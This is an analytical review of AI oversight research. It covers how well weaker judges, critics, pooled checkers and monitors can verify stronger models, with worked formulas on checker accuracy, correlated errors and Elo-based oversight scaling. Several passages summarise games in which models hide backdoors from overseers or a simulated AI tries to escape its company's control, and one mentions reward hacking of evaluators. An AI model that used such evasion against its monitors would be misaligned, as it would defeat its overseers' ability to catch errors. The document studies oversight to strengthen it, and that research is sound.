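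Even when checking an answer takes less computation than producing it, this may be true only for some claims. A completed grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution, but a claim that it has none comes with no such proof. One input can show that a program has a bug, but reviewers usually want to know that it has none, which no single input can show. The difficulty of checking also depends on who produced the answer. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program stops. A cooperative programmer can write one that obviously does, while a hostile programmer can make it hard to tell.

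### Wei's conditions for an easy check

In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei predicts that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026), a Chinese summary of Wei's post, lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify: the answer is objectively right or wrong, a check takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the check's result closely tracks the answer's real quality, and the check ranks answers instead of only passing or failing them.

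Wei also discusses tasks where checking is no easier than producing. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a scientific hypothesis is easy to propose but may take years to test. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as adding them, according to Wei's announcement of the post, which OKX reposted. Preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, checking a competition problem only requires comparing two answers, and a full set of tests makes checking code similarly simple.

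This account is more about what AI can learn than about whether a weaker judge can supervise it. A task that meets all five conditions hardly needs debate or a critic, because anyone can run the check. The answer key also has to come from someone who knows the answer. *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes coding tasks that come with tests from competition problems that need "privileged information" (the true answers). Someone overseeing a more capable model often has neither the tests nor the true answers.

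An easy check may also miss what matters. In one of Wei's examples, a product on the scale of Instagram takes a team years to build, but a few clicks are enough for anyone to see whether it works. Those clicks wouldn't reveal that it stores passwords unprotected. A check that closely tracks quality on ordinary answers can also stop tracking it once a model trains against the check, as the judge did in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment.

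### Checking answers to exam questions

Most questions in oversight experiments have a known answer, but a judge who doesn't have it can't quickly check a proposed one. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured what makes checking succeed on such questions. They tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 12 benchmarks. Every model answered each question 64 times and checked a sample of answers from all 15 models, reasoning before it approved or rejected each one. The researchers rated a question's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

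As questions got harder, checkers approved fewer of the right answers, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend. The transcripts suggest that checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a checker that gets a hard problem wrong rejects a correct answer. On hard questions, the checker made such a mistake in 39.1% of false rejections.

Checkers approved both right and wrong answers more often when a stronger model wrote them, but the effect was mainly on wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. In most pairings of writer and checker, the checker approved over 70% of right answers, and this share rose slightly as the writers improved.

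That example also pairs a Qwen checker with a Qwen writer, and Zhou and colleagues cite concurrent work in which checkers did particularly well on answers from other model families. But a shared model family can't explain the whole trend, which appeared in all three subject areas and for nearly every checker. The stronger models' success on easy questions can't explain it either, because the comparison used only questions that every model had got wrong at least once.

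Errors by strong models are harder to catch because they show fewer visible signs. A weak model may contradict itself, which a checker can notice without understanding the problem. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from that mistake, so each later step is consistent with the one before. Zhou and colleagues had another model search the solutions for surface errors, and it found fewer in those written by more capable models.

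Overall, models that were better at solving problems were also better at checking answers. On questions of medium difficulty, which the models solved 40–50% of the time, checking accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the checker's ability. On hard questions, which they solved 10–30% of the time, greater ability helped much less. The table gives balanced accuracy, where random guessing would score 50%.

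| Subject area | Questions | Checking accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2,347 | Rises at first, then levels off at about 65% |
| Knowledge | 1,196 | Flat, however able the checker |
| Reasoning in ordinary language | 901 | Below 50%, with no relation to the checker's ability |

A simple model shows how a checker can do worse than guessing. Suppose it solves each problem itself and approves only answers that match its own. Let *s* be the probability that it solves the problem, and *m* the probability that, when both it and the writer are wrong, they give the same wrong answer. Then

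$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[s - (1-s)\,m\right].$$

When *s* is 0.2, this is 40% if *m* is 0.5 and 58% if *m* is 0.05. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so two models seldom give the same one by chance. The reasoning questions were multiple-choice, so both models can choose the same plausible but wrong option. This may be why the two subjects differ, although the study did not test it.

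But re-solving probably doesn't explain the 17% catch rate. If the checker had only re-solved the problems, it would have had to reach the same wrong answer as Qwen3-32B in 83% of the cases where Qwen3-32B was wrong. It more likely followed some of the written arguments, as the judge did in the problem about letters on a secretary's desk.

A checker adds less when it catches a smaller share of the writer's errors. Suppose it approves 95% of right answers. If the writer is right half the time and the checker catches 68% of the errors, using only approved answers raises the share that are right from 50% to 75%. If the writer is right 90% of the time and the checker catches 17% of the errors, the share rises only from 90% to 91%.

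Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4o as the checker. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma 2 9B before checking, but only 2.5 points more accurate among the answers that GPT-4o approved. Checking helped most when the model writing the answers was of weak to medium ability. When that model was strong, replacing a 7-billion-parameter checker with GPT-4o made little difference, because neither caught many errors.

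Unlike these exam questions, a completed Sudoku grid is just as easy to check when the puzzle is hard, when an expert filled it in, or when the checker could never have solved it. If the judge becomes less accurate as the writer improves, the task probably has no short check that the judge can use, even if the judge's average accuracy is high.

### Facts that a model recognises but can't recall

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts so that they could study memory without the influence of a model's earlier reading. One was that something called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open models on ten phrasings of each fact, then tested whether the models could name the cure, confirm the right cure when shown it, and reject a wrong one.

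All eight models learned to recognise facts before they could recall them. For a time, recognition was well above chance while recall was close to zero. Further training closed the gap in most models. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed and recognition faded more slowly. When they changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, without stating that the old answer was now false, the models recalled the new answer but confirmed both the new and the old one.

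The same gap appears in commercial models for moderately obscure facts. When asked for the final scores of NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Suppose two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and the model's verdicts on the two scores are independent. The model would accept only the correct score 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of the time and only the incorrect one 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4% of the time. In the other 27% of cases, it would accept both or neither.

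Recognising a fact requires some exposure to it. Stock prices appear widely online, and the models both recalled and recognised recent ones well. Winning lottery numbers get little lasting coverage, and the models never became reliable at both recalling and recognising them. More reasoning didn't meaningfully improve recall or overall recognition. The gap between recognition and recall can therefore help a judge who has half-forgotten a fact, but not one who has never encountered it. When a more capable model reports a new result, the judge is more likely never to have encountered it.

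Asking a second model is also less of a safeguard than it seems, because both models can make the same mistakes. On questions about stock prices, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each more than 90% accurate, but they got the same questions wrong more than twice as often as they would by chance.

### Judging one answer and writing the answer key

If a task has no ready-made check, a model can try to write one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that can judge a given answer can also specify every acceptable answer. In its simplest task, a model saw 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and either judged the words one at a time or listed all that fitted. Listing scored lower than judging throughout. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing.

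This gap came from the form of the answer. When asked to write the rule as a short program, the same models scored about 0.99, higher than they scored at judging. Letting GPT-5.1 reason before answering reduced its gap from 0.259 to 0.008. Changing the instructions can therefore remove a measured gap even when the words and the rule stay the same.

Writing tests for code is harder than judging a given program, because the model has to work out the rule from a description. The Qwen models judged whether programs were correct with an F1 of 0.74–0.90, but the tests they wrote for the same problems accepted only 19–42% of correct programs. These tests also rejected at least 94% of wrong programs, so they could look reliable to anyone who tried them only on faulty code.

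The usual fault was a wrong expected output. Of 164 test sets written by a 14-billion-parameter model, 115 ran properly but rejected the known correct program for this reason. Discarding every set that rejected the known correct program cut false rejections of other correct programs from 58–92% to at most 5% for most models, but it also removed most of the tests. Replacing the wrong expected outputs with the correct program's outputs worked better. It raised the share of usable sets from 20.7% to 69.0%, and the repaired tests still caught 94.6% of wrong programs, so the model had chosen good inputs.

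So whether code can be checked can depend on already having a correct program, which an overseer may not have. Reasoning narrowed the gap between judging code and writing tests for Claude Opus but not for GPT-5.1.

Reviewing a faulty key is also difficult, because the reviewer can't see what is missing from it. After allowing for false alarms on correct keys, Chen and colleagues found that models detected about 30% of planted extra entries but only 9% of planted omissions. Training with an incomplete key penalizes a model for correct answers that the key's author didn't think of. In training on an exact word task, basing rewards on a model-written key instead of the true key lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points.

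### Pooling weak checkers

Several imperfect checks may do better than one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, which combines the verdicts of 33 models of up to 72 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver chose one. A simple average of scores from ten highly ranked checkers barely beat taking the first answer (69.1% against 68.4%), because poor checkers counted as much as good ones. Weaver instead estimates how accurate each checker is and gives the better ones more weight.

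It does so mostly from how often the checkers agree. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right, and let *J* be Youden's *J* for each checker, the share of right answers it approves minus the share of wrong ones. If two checkers *i* and *j* err independently, then

$$\Pr(\text{both approve}) - \Pr(i \text{ approves})\Pr(j \text{ approves}) = p(1-p)\,J_i J_j.$$

When half the answers are right, two checkers that each have a *J* of 0.5 will both approve an answer 6.25 percentage points more often than unrelated guessers would. With three or more checkers, comparing this excess across pairs shows how accurate each checker is. Weaver needs true labels for about 1% of the questions, mainly to estimate *p*.

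The table shows the share of questions on which each method picked a right answer. The "perfect checker" picks a right answer whenever the 100 attempts include one. The last column shows the share of the gap between the first answer and the perfect checker that Weaver closes.

| Benchmark | First answer | Most common answer | Weaver | Perfect checker | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 78.0% | 83.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% | 75% |
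| GPQA Diamond, hard science questions | 42.9% | 47.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% | 77% |
| MMLU College | 82.6% | 84.1% | 94.9% | 96.0% | 92% |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9% | 74.4% | 90.2% | 92.0% | 92% |

Weaver recovers a large share on every benchmark, so a single checker's failure doesn't show that a task is uncheckable. But MATH500 is the only benchmark without multiple-choice questions. On the others, a model that guesses 100 times will often pick the right option at least once, so the perfect checker's score includes lucky guesses as well as knowledge.

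The method also depends on the checkers' errors being independent. If two checkers tend to make the same errors, they agree more often, and the calculation overestimates their accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that each additional checker helped less, partly because the checkers shared biases on hard examples. The checkers and the writer were also of similar size, so the experiment doesn't test whether pooled checkers can supervise a much stronger model. Weaver worked less well on AIMO 2024, a harder mathematics benchmark, because so few of the answers were right.

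### Research proposals without an answer key

In all these studies, somebody could look up or compute the right answer afterwards, but nobody can do that for a research proposal without carrying out the research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

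Producing the proposals was much easier than agreeing about them. Before any discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time. Agreement reached 68% for preferences that researchers were highly confident in after discussion. Baig and colleagues attribute this increase to the combination of discussion and filtering for confidence, but their breakdown suggests that discussion alone did little. Across all confidence levels, agreement with researchers from outside the discussion went from 53% to 49%.

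The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher scored one at least two points higher than the other. Another researcher would agree with an estimated 77% of these labels. On the 50 pairs where a second researcher had scored both proposals, the two researchers agreed 83% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the worst matched about 41%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance.

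Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest. It matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60%, the model matched only about 23% on the other 18 pairs, far worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, even though they had been instructed not to focus on that. Removing the question raised models' accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 points. At least part of the shortfall therefore comes from models applying a different standard, which a developer might be able to correct.

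A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and 60 more to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. More effort might help both. General ability doesn't seem to be enough, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

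TASTE's labels record which proposals researchers preferred. Nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research, so these scores don't measure correctness the way accuracy on a mathematics benchmark does. If a critic or a debate raised a model's score on TASTE, the model would have become better at predicting these researchers' preferences, but not necessarily at choosing research.

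## Forecasting failure before a method is used

A developer who needs labels for research proposals has to choose an oversight method before knowing whether it will work. Researchers have mostly explained successes and failures after seeing the results. A forecast must use something the developer can measure beforehand, and researchers have proposed the capability gap, the errors that two models share, and the critic's lead over the judge.

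### Success as a function of the capability gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is the main attempt to predict success from the size of the gap. It treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it. Up to 14 language models played four such games in both roles. The last column of the table gives the paper's estimates of how often the overseer would succeed against a model 400 points above it in general ability.

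| Game | How the overseer wins | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Overseen model's skill as general ability rises | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | The judge picks the right answer after three rounds | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one hidden opponent among them | Rises steeply | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | The overseer spots a program with a deliberately hidden fault | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
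| Wargames | A monitor keeps a simulated AI from escaping its company's control | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The points are Elo ratings, the measure from chess. Each model gets two ratings in each game, one as overseer and one as the overseen model. The overseer's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{overseen}} - E_{\text{overseer}})/400}}.$$

An overseer with the same rating as the model it oversees wins 50% of the time. Its win rate falls to 36% if the model leads by 100 points and to 9% if the model leads by 400.

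These ratings describe skill at one game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They assume that skill at a game depends on general ability *g* in three stages:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below *g*₁, a model is too weak to play sensibly, so small improvements in general ability don't raise its skill. Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill. Above *g*₂, skill stops rising because there is nothing left to learn.

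The researchers checked this shape on a game in which two players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21. Whoever takes the last token wins, so a player who always leaves a multiple of five can't lose. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings roughly followed the curve, levelling off once the models had found the winning rule. In the four oversight games, the models didn't always cover all three stages, so the researchers used a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters to decide whether to fit a floor, a ceiling, both or a straight line.

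The overseer and the overseen model need separate slopes because their roles require different skills. In the code game, better models produced working backdoors more often, but better overseers were hardly better at spotting them. In debate, using a stronger model for both debaters strengthens the honest debater as well as the dishonest one, which probably explains why the debaters' line is flat.

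If the line is flat, the debaters' ability makes no difference, and a given judge is as likely to succeed against debaters 100 points above it as against debaters 300 points above it. The judge's own ability then predicts success, and the gap matters only because a wider gap may mean a weaker judge.

Engels and colleagues' estimate of 51.7% for debate is close to a forecast of failure, because it is 1.7 percentage points above guessing. Elasky and colleagues summarise the study as finding that debate had the highest success rate of the four games at a fixed gap. But as Engels and colleagues point out, a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games.

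### Whether intermediate overseers help

The estimates in the table allow for intermediate overseers. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. The gap between overseer and model is smaller at each step, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each step.

Suppose both slopes are 1 and the target model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. Let *D* be the target's lead in the game itself, meaning its rating as the overseen model minus the first overseer's rating as overseer. With *n* equal steps, the formula from Engels and colleagues becomes

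$$p(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(D - 400 + 400/n)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

If *D* is 400, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. With one model halfway between, the overseen model leads by 200 points in each of two games. The overseer has a 24% chance of winning each game and a 6% chance of winning both, so adding the intermediate overseer lowers the chance of success.

If *D* is 0, neither side leads in the game despite the 400-point gap in general ability, and a single step succeeds half of the time. With a model halfway between the two sides, the overseer leads by 200 points in each game and has a 76% chance of winning each and a 58% chance of winning both. A third step would lower the chance of winning every game to 56%.

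The gap in general ability is the same in both cases, but between equally able models the first task would favour neither, while the second would favour the overseer by 400 points. By the formula, two steps do as well as one when the task gives the overseer an advantage of about 174 points. Below that, splitting the gap in two lowers the chance of success, because it adds another step that can fail.

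A developer who hopes to supervise a very capable model through a chain of weaker ones first has to know how often the overseer wins the task when both models are equally capable. Engels and colleagues suggest choosing oversight games that favour the overseer at the start and in which the overseer gains more from extra ability than the overseen model does. Their calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that, if the overseer wins a game, the overseen model is fit to oversee the next one. The second assumption is a large one, because detecting a backdoor in a program doesn't make the model that wrote it trustworthy.

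### How well the curves fit

The 14 models had Arena ratings between 1103 and 1377. Even if the overseer is the weakest of them, a model 400 points above it would have a rating of 1503, which is 126 points above the strongest model in the study. All four success rates are therefore extrapolations, and they assume that no line levels off beyond the tested range.

That assumption is doubtful for the code game. Even the strongest models didn't significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers, and the overseen model would have to gain about 380 rating points to get from there to the estimated 90%. But stronger models did better only because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no better at escaping detection than those of weaker models. Once nearly every backdoor works, the success rate should therefore level off. The 10.0% estimate may be too pessimistic,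 at least for backdoors of this simple kind.

Even within one game, a forecast needs the ability of both models, not just the gap between them, because the effect of a 400-point gap depends on how strong the models are. As both models get stronger, the same gap favours the overseer more in Mafia, where the overseer's slope is steeper, and less in the code game, where the overseen model's slope is steeper.

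The debate results come from only 20 questions per dataset, across four datasets, so a single pairing of judge and debaters that scores 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Pooling many pairings reduces the error, but only to a limited extent because they all debated the same 20 questions. The judge's skill rose with general ability on TruthfulQA, QuALITY and PrOntoQA, but on BoolQ neither judges' nor debaters' skill changed much with general ability. This may be because the models already knew about BoolQ's subjects, but the study didn't test this.

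Engels and colleagues also measure general ability only by Arena ratings, which partly reflect which style of answer people like. They suspect that this caused some of the poor fit for weaker models in the token game. The overseen models were also following instructions to deceive, and none had learned to do so in training.

The extrapolation is easy to check. Developers have released much stronger models since early 2025, so researchers could replay the four games with real gaps of 400 points and compare the results with the published estimates. They could also run a partial test on the original data by fitting the curves to pairs of models that are close together and predicting the results of the pairs that are furthest apart.

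### Overseers that make the same mistakes

An overseer may be as capable as the model it oversees and still miss the model's errors because it makes them too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this overlap with a score they call CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated:

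$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{chance}}}{1 - c_{\text{chance}}}.$$

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 49% of the questions and both wrong on 9%, and they would pick the same wrong option in a third of the cases where both are wrong. They would therefore agree on 52% of the questions by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. A κ of 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means complete agreement. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects whether the models are confident in the same wrong answers.

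Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-form answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges approved more answers from models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because capable judges resemble capable models, whose answers are more often right. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Qwen2.5-7B scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for Llama).

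This suggests that a judge's leniency is partly predictable, but the experiment did not involve debate or critics. It is reasonable to expect a critic to help most when it doesn't share the judge's errors, but nobody has yet shown that κ between critic and judge predicts how much the critic helps.

For weak-to-strong training, Goel and colleagues tested similarity as a forecast by measuring it before training. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the student improved less on tasks where its errors resembled the supervisor's. The correlation was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models, which accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation. Much of the original correlation probably arises because they measured improvement from the student's own starting accuracy. A student that starts far below its supervisor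 has more to gain and also disagrees with the supervisor more.

The same experiment calls into question the ceiling used to calculate the performance gap recovered, which is the accuracy of a student trained on true answers. On test questions that this student got wrong and the supervisor got right, a student trained on the supervisor's answers was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues conclude that students also learn new facts or skills from their supervisors, so training on true answers isn't a real upper limit. Some of the 42.2% may be noise, since two training runs of the same model never make quite the same mistakes.

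*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need labels for the task. It compares the weak and strong models' internal representations of the examples to estimate how much the strong model can express that the weak model can't. In their theory, the strong model learns the weak model's errors that fall within this gap and drops the rest.

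In their toy example, the strong model represents a true value exactly, while the weak model sees it mixed with noise. With a signal that is 60% truth, the weak model's labels equal 0.6 times the true value plus zero-mean noise, and their mean squared error is 0.4. The strong student's main features can't express the noise, so on new examples it predicts 0.6 times the true value, even if it reproduced every noisy label in training. Its mean squared error is 0.4², or 0.16, all of it from the systematic underestimate.

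Xue and colleagues tested the measure on molecular properties and five language tasks. In each of three set-ups, they kept the same strong model as the student and varied the supervisor, using 150 small models in one, 22 in another and 28 in the third. The measure correlated strongly with the student's final error, even when they retrained a whole language model, a case the theory doesn't cover. This is a fairer test than most because the formula came from theory and not from these tasks. But the measure only ranks supervisors for a given student and doesn't show whether the best one is good enough. Using it also requires access to both models' internals and two well-chosen settings, which may take some labels to find on a new task.

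One study favours supervisors that differ from the student, and the other favours supervisors whose representations cover more of what the student can express. These findings are compatible because the studies measure different things. The student has fewer errors to copy when the supervisor shares its knowledge, but the supervisor can't correct errors that they both make.

### Why more judges are a poor substitute

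If a developer can't find out how accurate a judge is, it is tempting to ask several judges and rely on their agreement. Shared errors make this misleading. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had a panel of nine AI judges classify 1,000 items. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

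*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof that correlations between pairs of judges don't determine how often all of them are wrong together. For example, suppose three judges are each wrong half of the time and any two of them err independently. If either none or exactly two of them err on each question, all three are never wrong at once. But the pairwise correlations would be the same if either one or all three erred on each question, and then the judges would be unanimous and wrong on a quarter of the questions.

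A developer who picks a stronger critic to gain an advantage over the judge may also get one that misses more of what the overseen model misses. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found higher error correlations among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports only that higher accuracy doesn't necessarily make judges' errors more independent. Using a different kind of judge may not be enough to avoid shared errors, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and two specialised decision models.

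Shared errors also undermine accuracy estimates based only on agreement, like those Weaver used to weight its checkers. Contradictions can reveal some errors without labels, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes, because a model that accepts both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them. But a model can be consistent and wrong, so the absence of contradictions is only weak evidence of accuracy.

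### Auditing the critic and the judge

Elasky and colleagues' audit measures whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone. They developed it from five pairings whose results they already knew. Their experiments with prompts show that such an audit has to be specific to the judge and the prompt. A simpler prompt improved the Qwen judge's unaided verdicts but lowered the gpt-oss judge's macro-F1 from 0.792 to 0.723, partly because the gpt-oss judge more often failed to give its verdict in a usable format.

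This rerun is also a small check of the rule. The gpt-oss critic scored about 0.73 on its own, so under the simpler prompt it no longer trailed the judge, but it had no real lead either. The rule predicts no gain in that case, and adding one critique changed the judge's score by −0.011, which wasn't significant. However, the rerun used the same problems, solutions and critiques as before.

The mathematics problems in the June update of *When does debate help a weak judge* come closest to a test on new tasks. Three pairings judged both code and mathematics. The table shows how much a judge's score rose when it saw one critique as well as the answer.

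| Pairing | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B/35B | +0.185 | +0.068 |
| gpt-oss-120B/20B | −0.016 | −0.023 |
| Qwen3.5-35B/Qwen3-4B | +0.023 | 0.000 |

A forecast of the mathematics results based on the code results would have correctly identified which pairing would benefit, but predicted nearly three times the actual benefit. With open consultancy as the baseline, the forecast would have failed for gpt-oss, which gained from full debate on mathematics but not on code. This comparison tests whether results carry over between tasks, but not the audit itself, because the update doesn't report the critic's lead over the judge on mathematics.

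### What a genuine forecast would require

| Forecast | What the developer needs in advance | Test on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap (Engels and colleagues) | Results of many models in the same game, and their general ability | None at the gaps it forecasts |
| Critic's lead over the judge (Elasky and colleagues) | True labels for a sample of the intended tasks, and the final prompts | Mathematics, but without measuring the lead |
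| Shared errors (Goel and colleagues) | Both models' answers to the same questions, and their accuracy | Measured before training on 15 tasks, with no prediction fixed for further tasks |
| Overlap of representations (Xue and colleagues) | Access to both models' internals, and two settings | Several tasks, but only for ranking supervisors of one student |

No published study appears to have committed to a forecast of this kind before testing it on new tasks with new models. Weak-to-strong training shows the need for such a study, because a method that worked on chat preferences brought no measurable gain on production data.

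Five pairings are too few to establish a rule found after seeing the results. A measure unrelated to success still has a one in ten chance of being highest for the three successful pairings. With seven independent measures of this kind, the chance that at least one perfectly separates the successful pairings from the others is about 52%. The generation-verification gap, which the researchers reject as the explanation, also separates them perfectly.

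A proper test would start with a published cut-off, for example that a critique will help if the critic's lead is above 0.05. The researchers would measure the lead on one sample of each new task and the benefit on another, so that the same lucky questions couldn't raise both. They would include pairings where they expect failure, since a rule that always predicts success is no use for forecasting failure. Some of the critics and judges should come from different model families. The baseline should also be fixed beforehand, because the gpt-oss result on mathematics counts as a success or a failure depending on which baseline is used.

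A forecaster who guesses at random has a 2% chance of being right about 15 or more of 20 new pairings. The rule should also beat simple alternatives that would have fitted the original five pairings equally well, such as predicting success for the most capable pairings.

An audit of about 120 problems can detect a large benefit but can't distinguish a benefit of 0.05 from none. On the 120 logic puzzles, the estimated benefit of one critique for the Gemini judge was 0.177, with an interval from 0.074 to 0.279. Elasky and colleagues needed 976 programming problems to detect a critique's benefit of 0.046 for their stronger judge.

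Those labels are the main difficulty, because people want oversight methods for tasks where nobody has reliable labels. Models can supply labels cheaply, but their mistakes can reverse an audit's result. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 answers and a critic on 90. On ten of the answers, the labelling model makes the same mistake as the judge, and the critic is right. Those ten answers are counted as correct for the judge and wrong for the critic, so the judge appears to score 90 and the critic 80. The developer would then reject a critic that could have corrected the errors the judge and labelling model share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* also cites work by Dorner and colleagues on how little a small set of true labels can do to correct a judge that is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

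Researchers can partly work around this in three ways. They can plant errors in good work, as they did with code and research reports, but planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones a capable model makes by itself. They can audit on easier tasks that experts can label, but the critic's advantage may disappear on harder tasks. Or they can use questions whose answers will become known later, such as the result of an experiment already under way, and record the judge's and critic's verdicts before the answer arrives. This gives true labels for difficult work without anyone knowing the answer at the time, but it is limited to questions of this kind, and researchers must wait for the answers.
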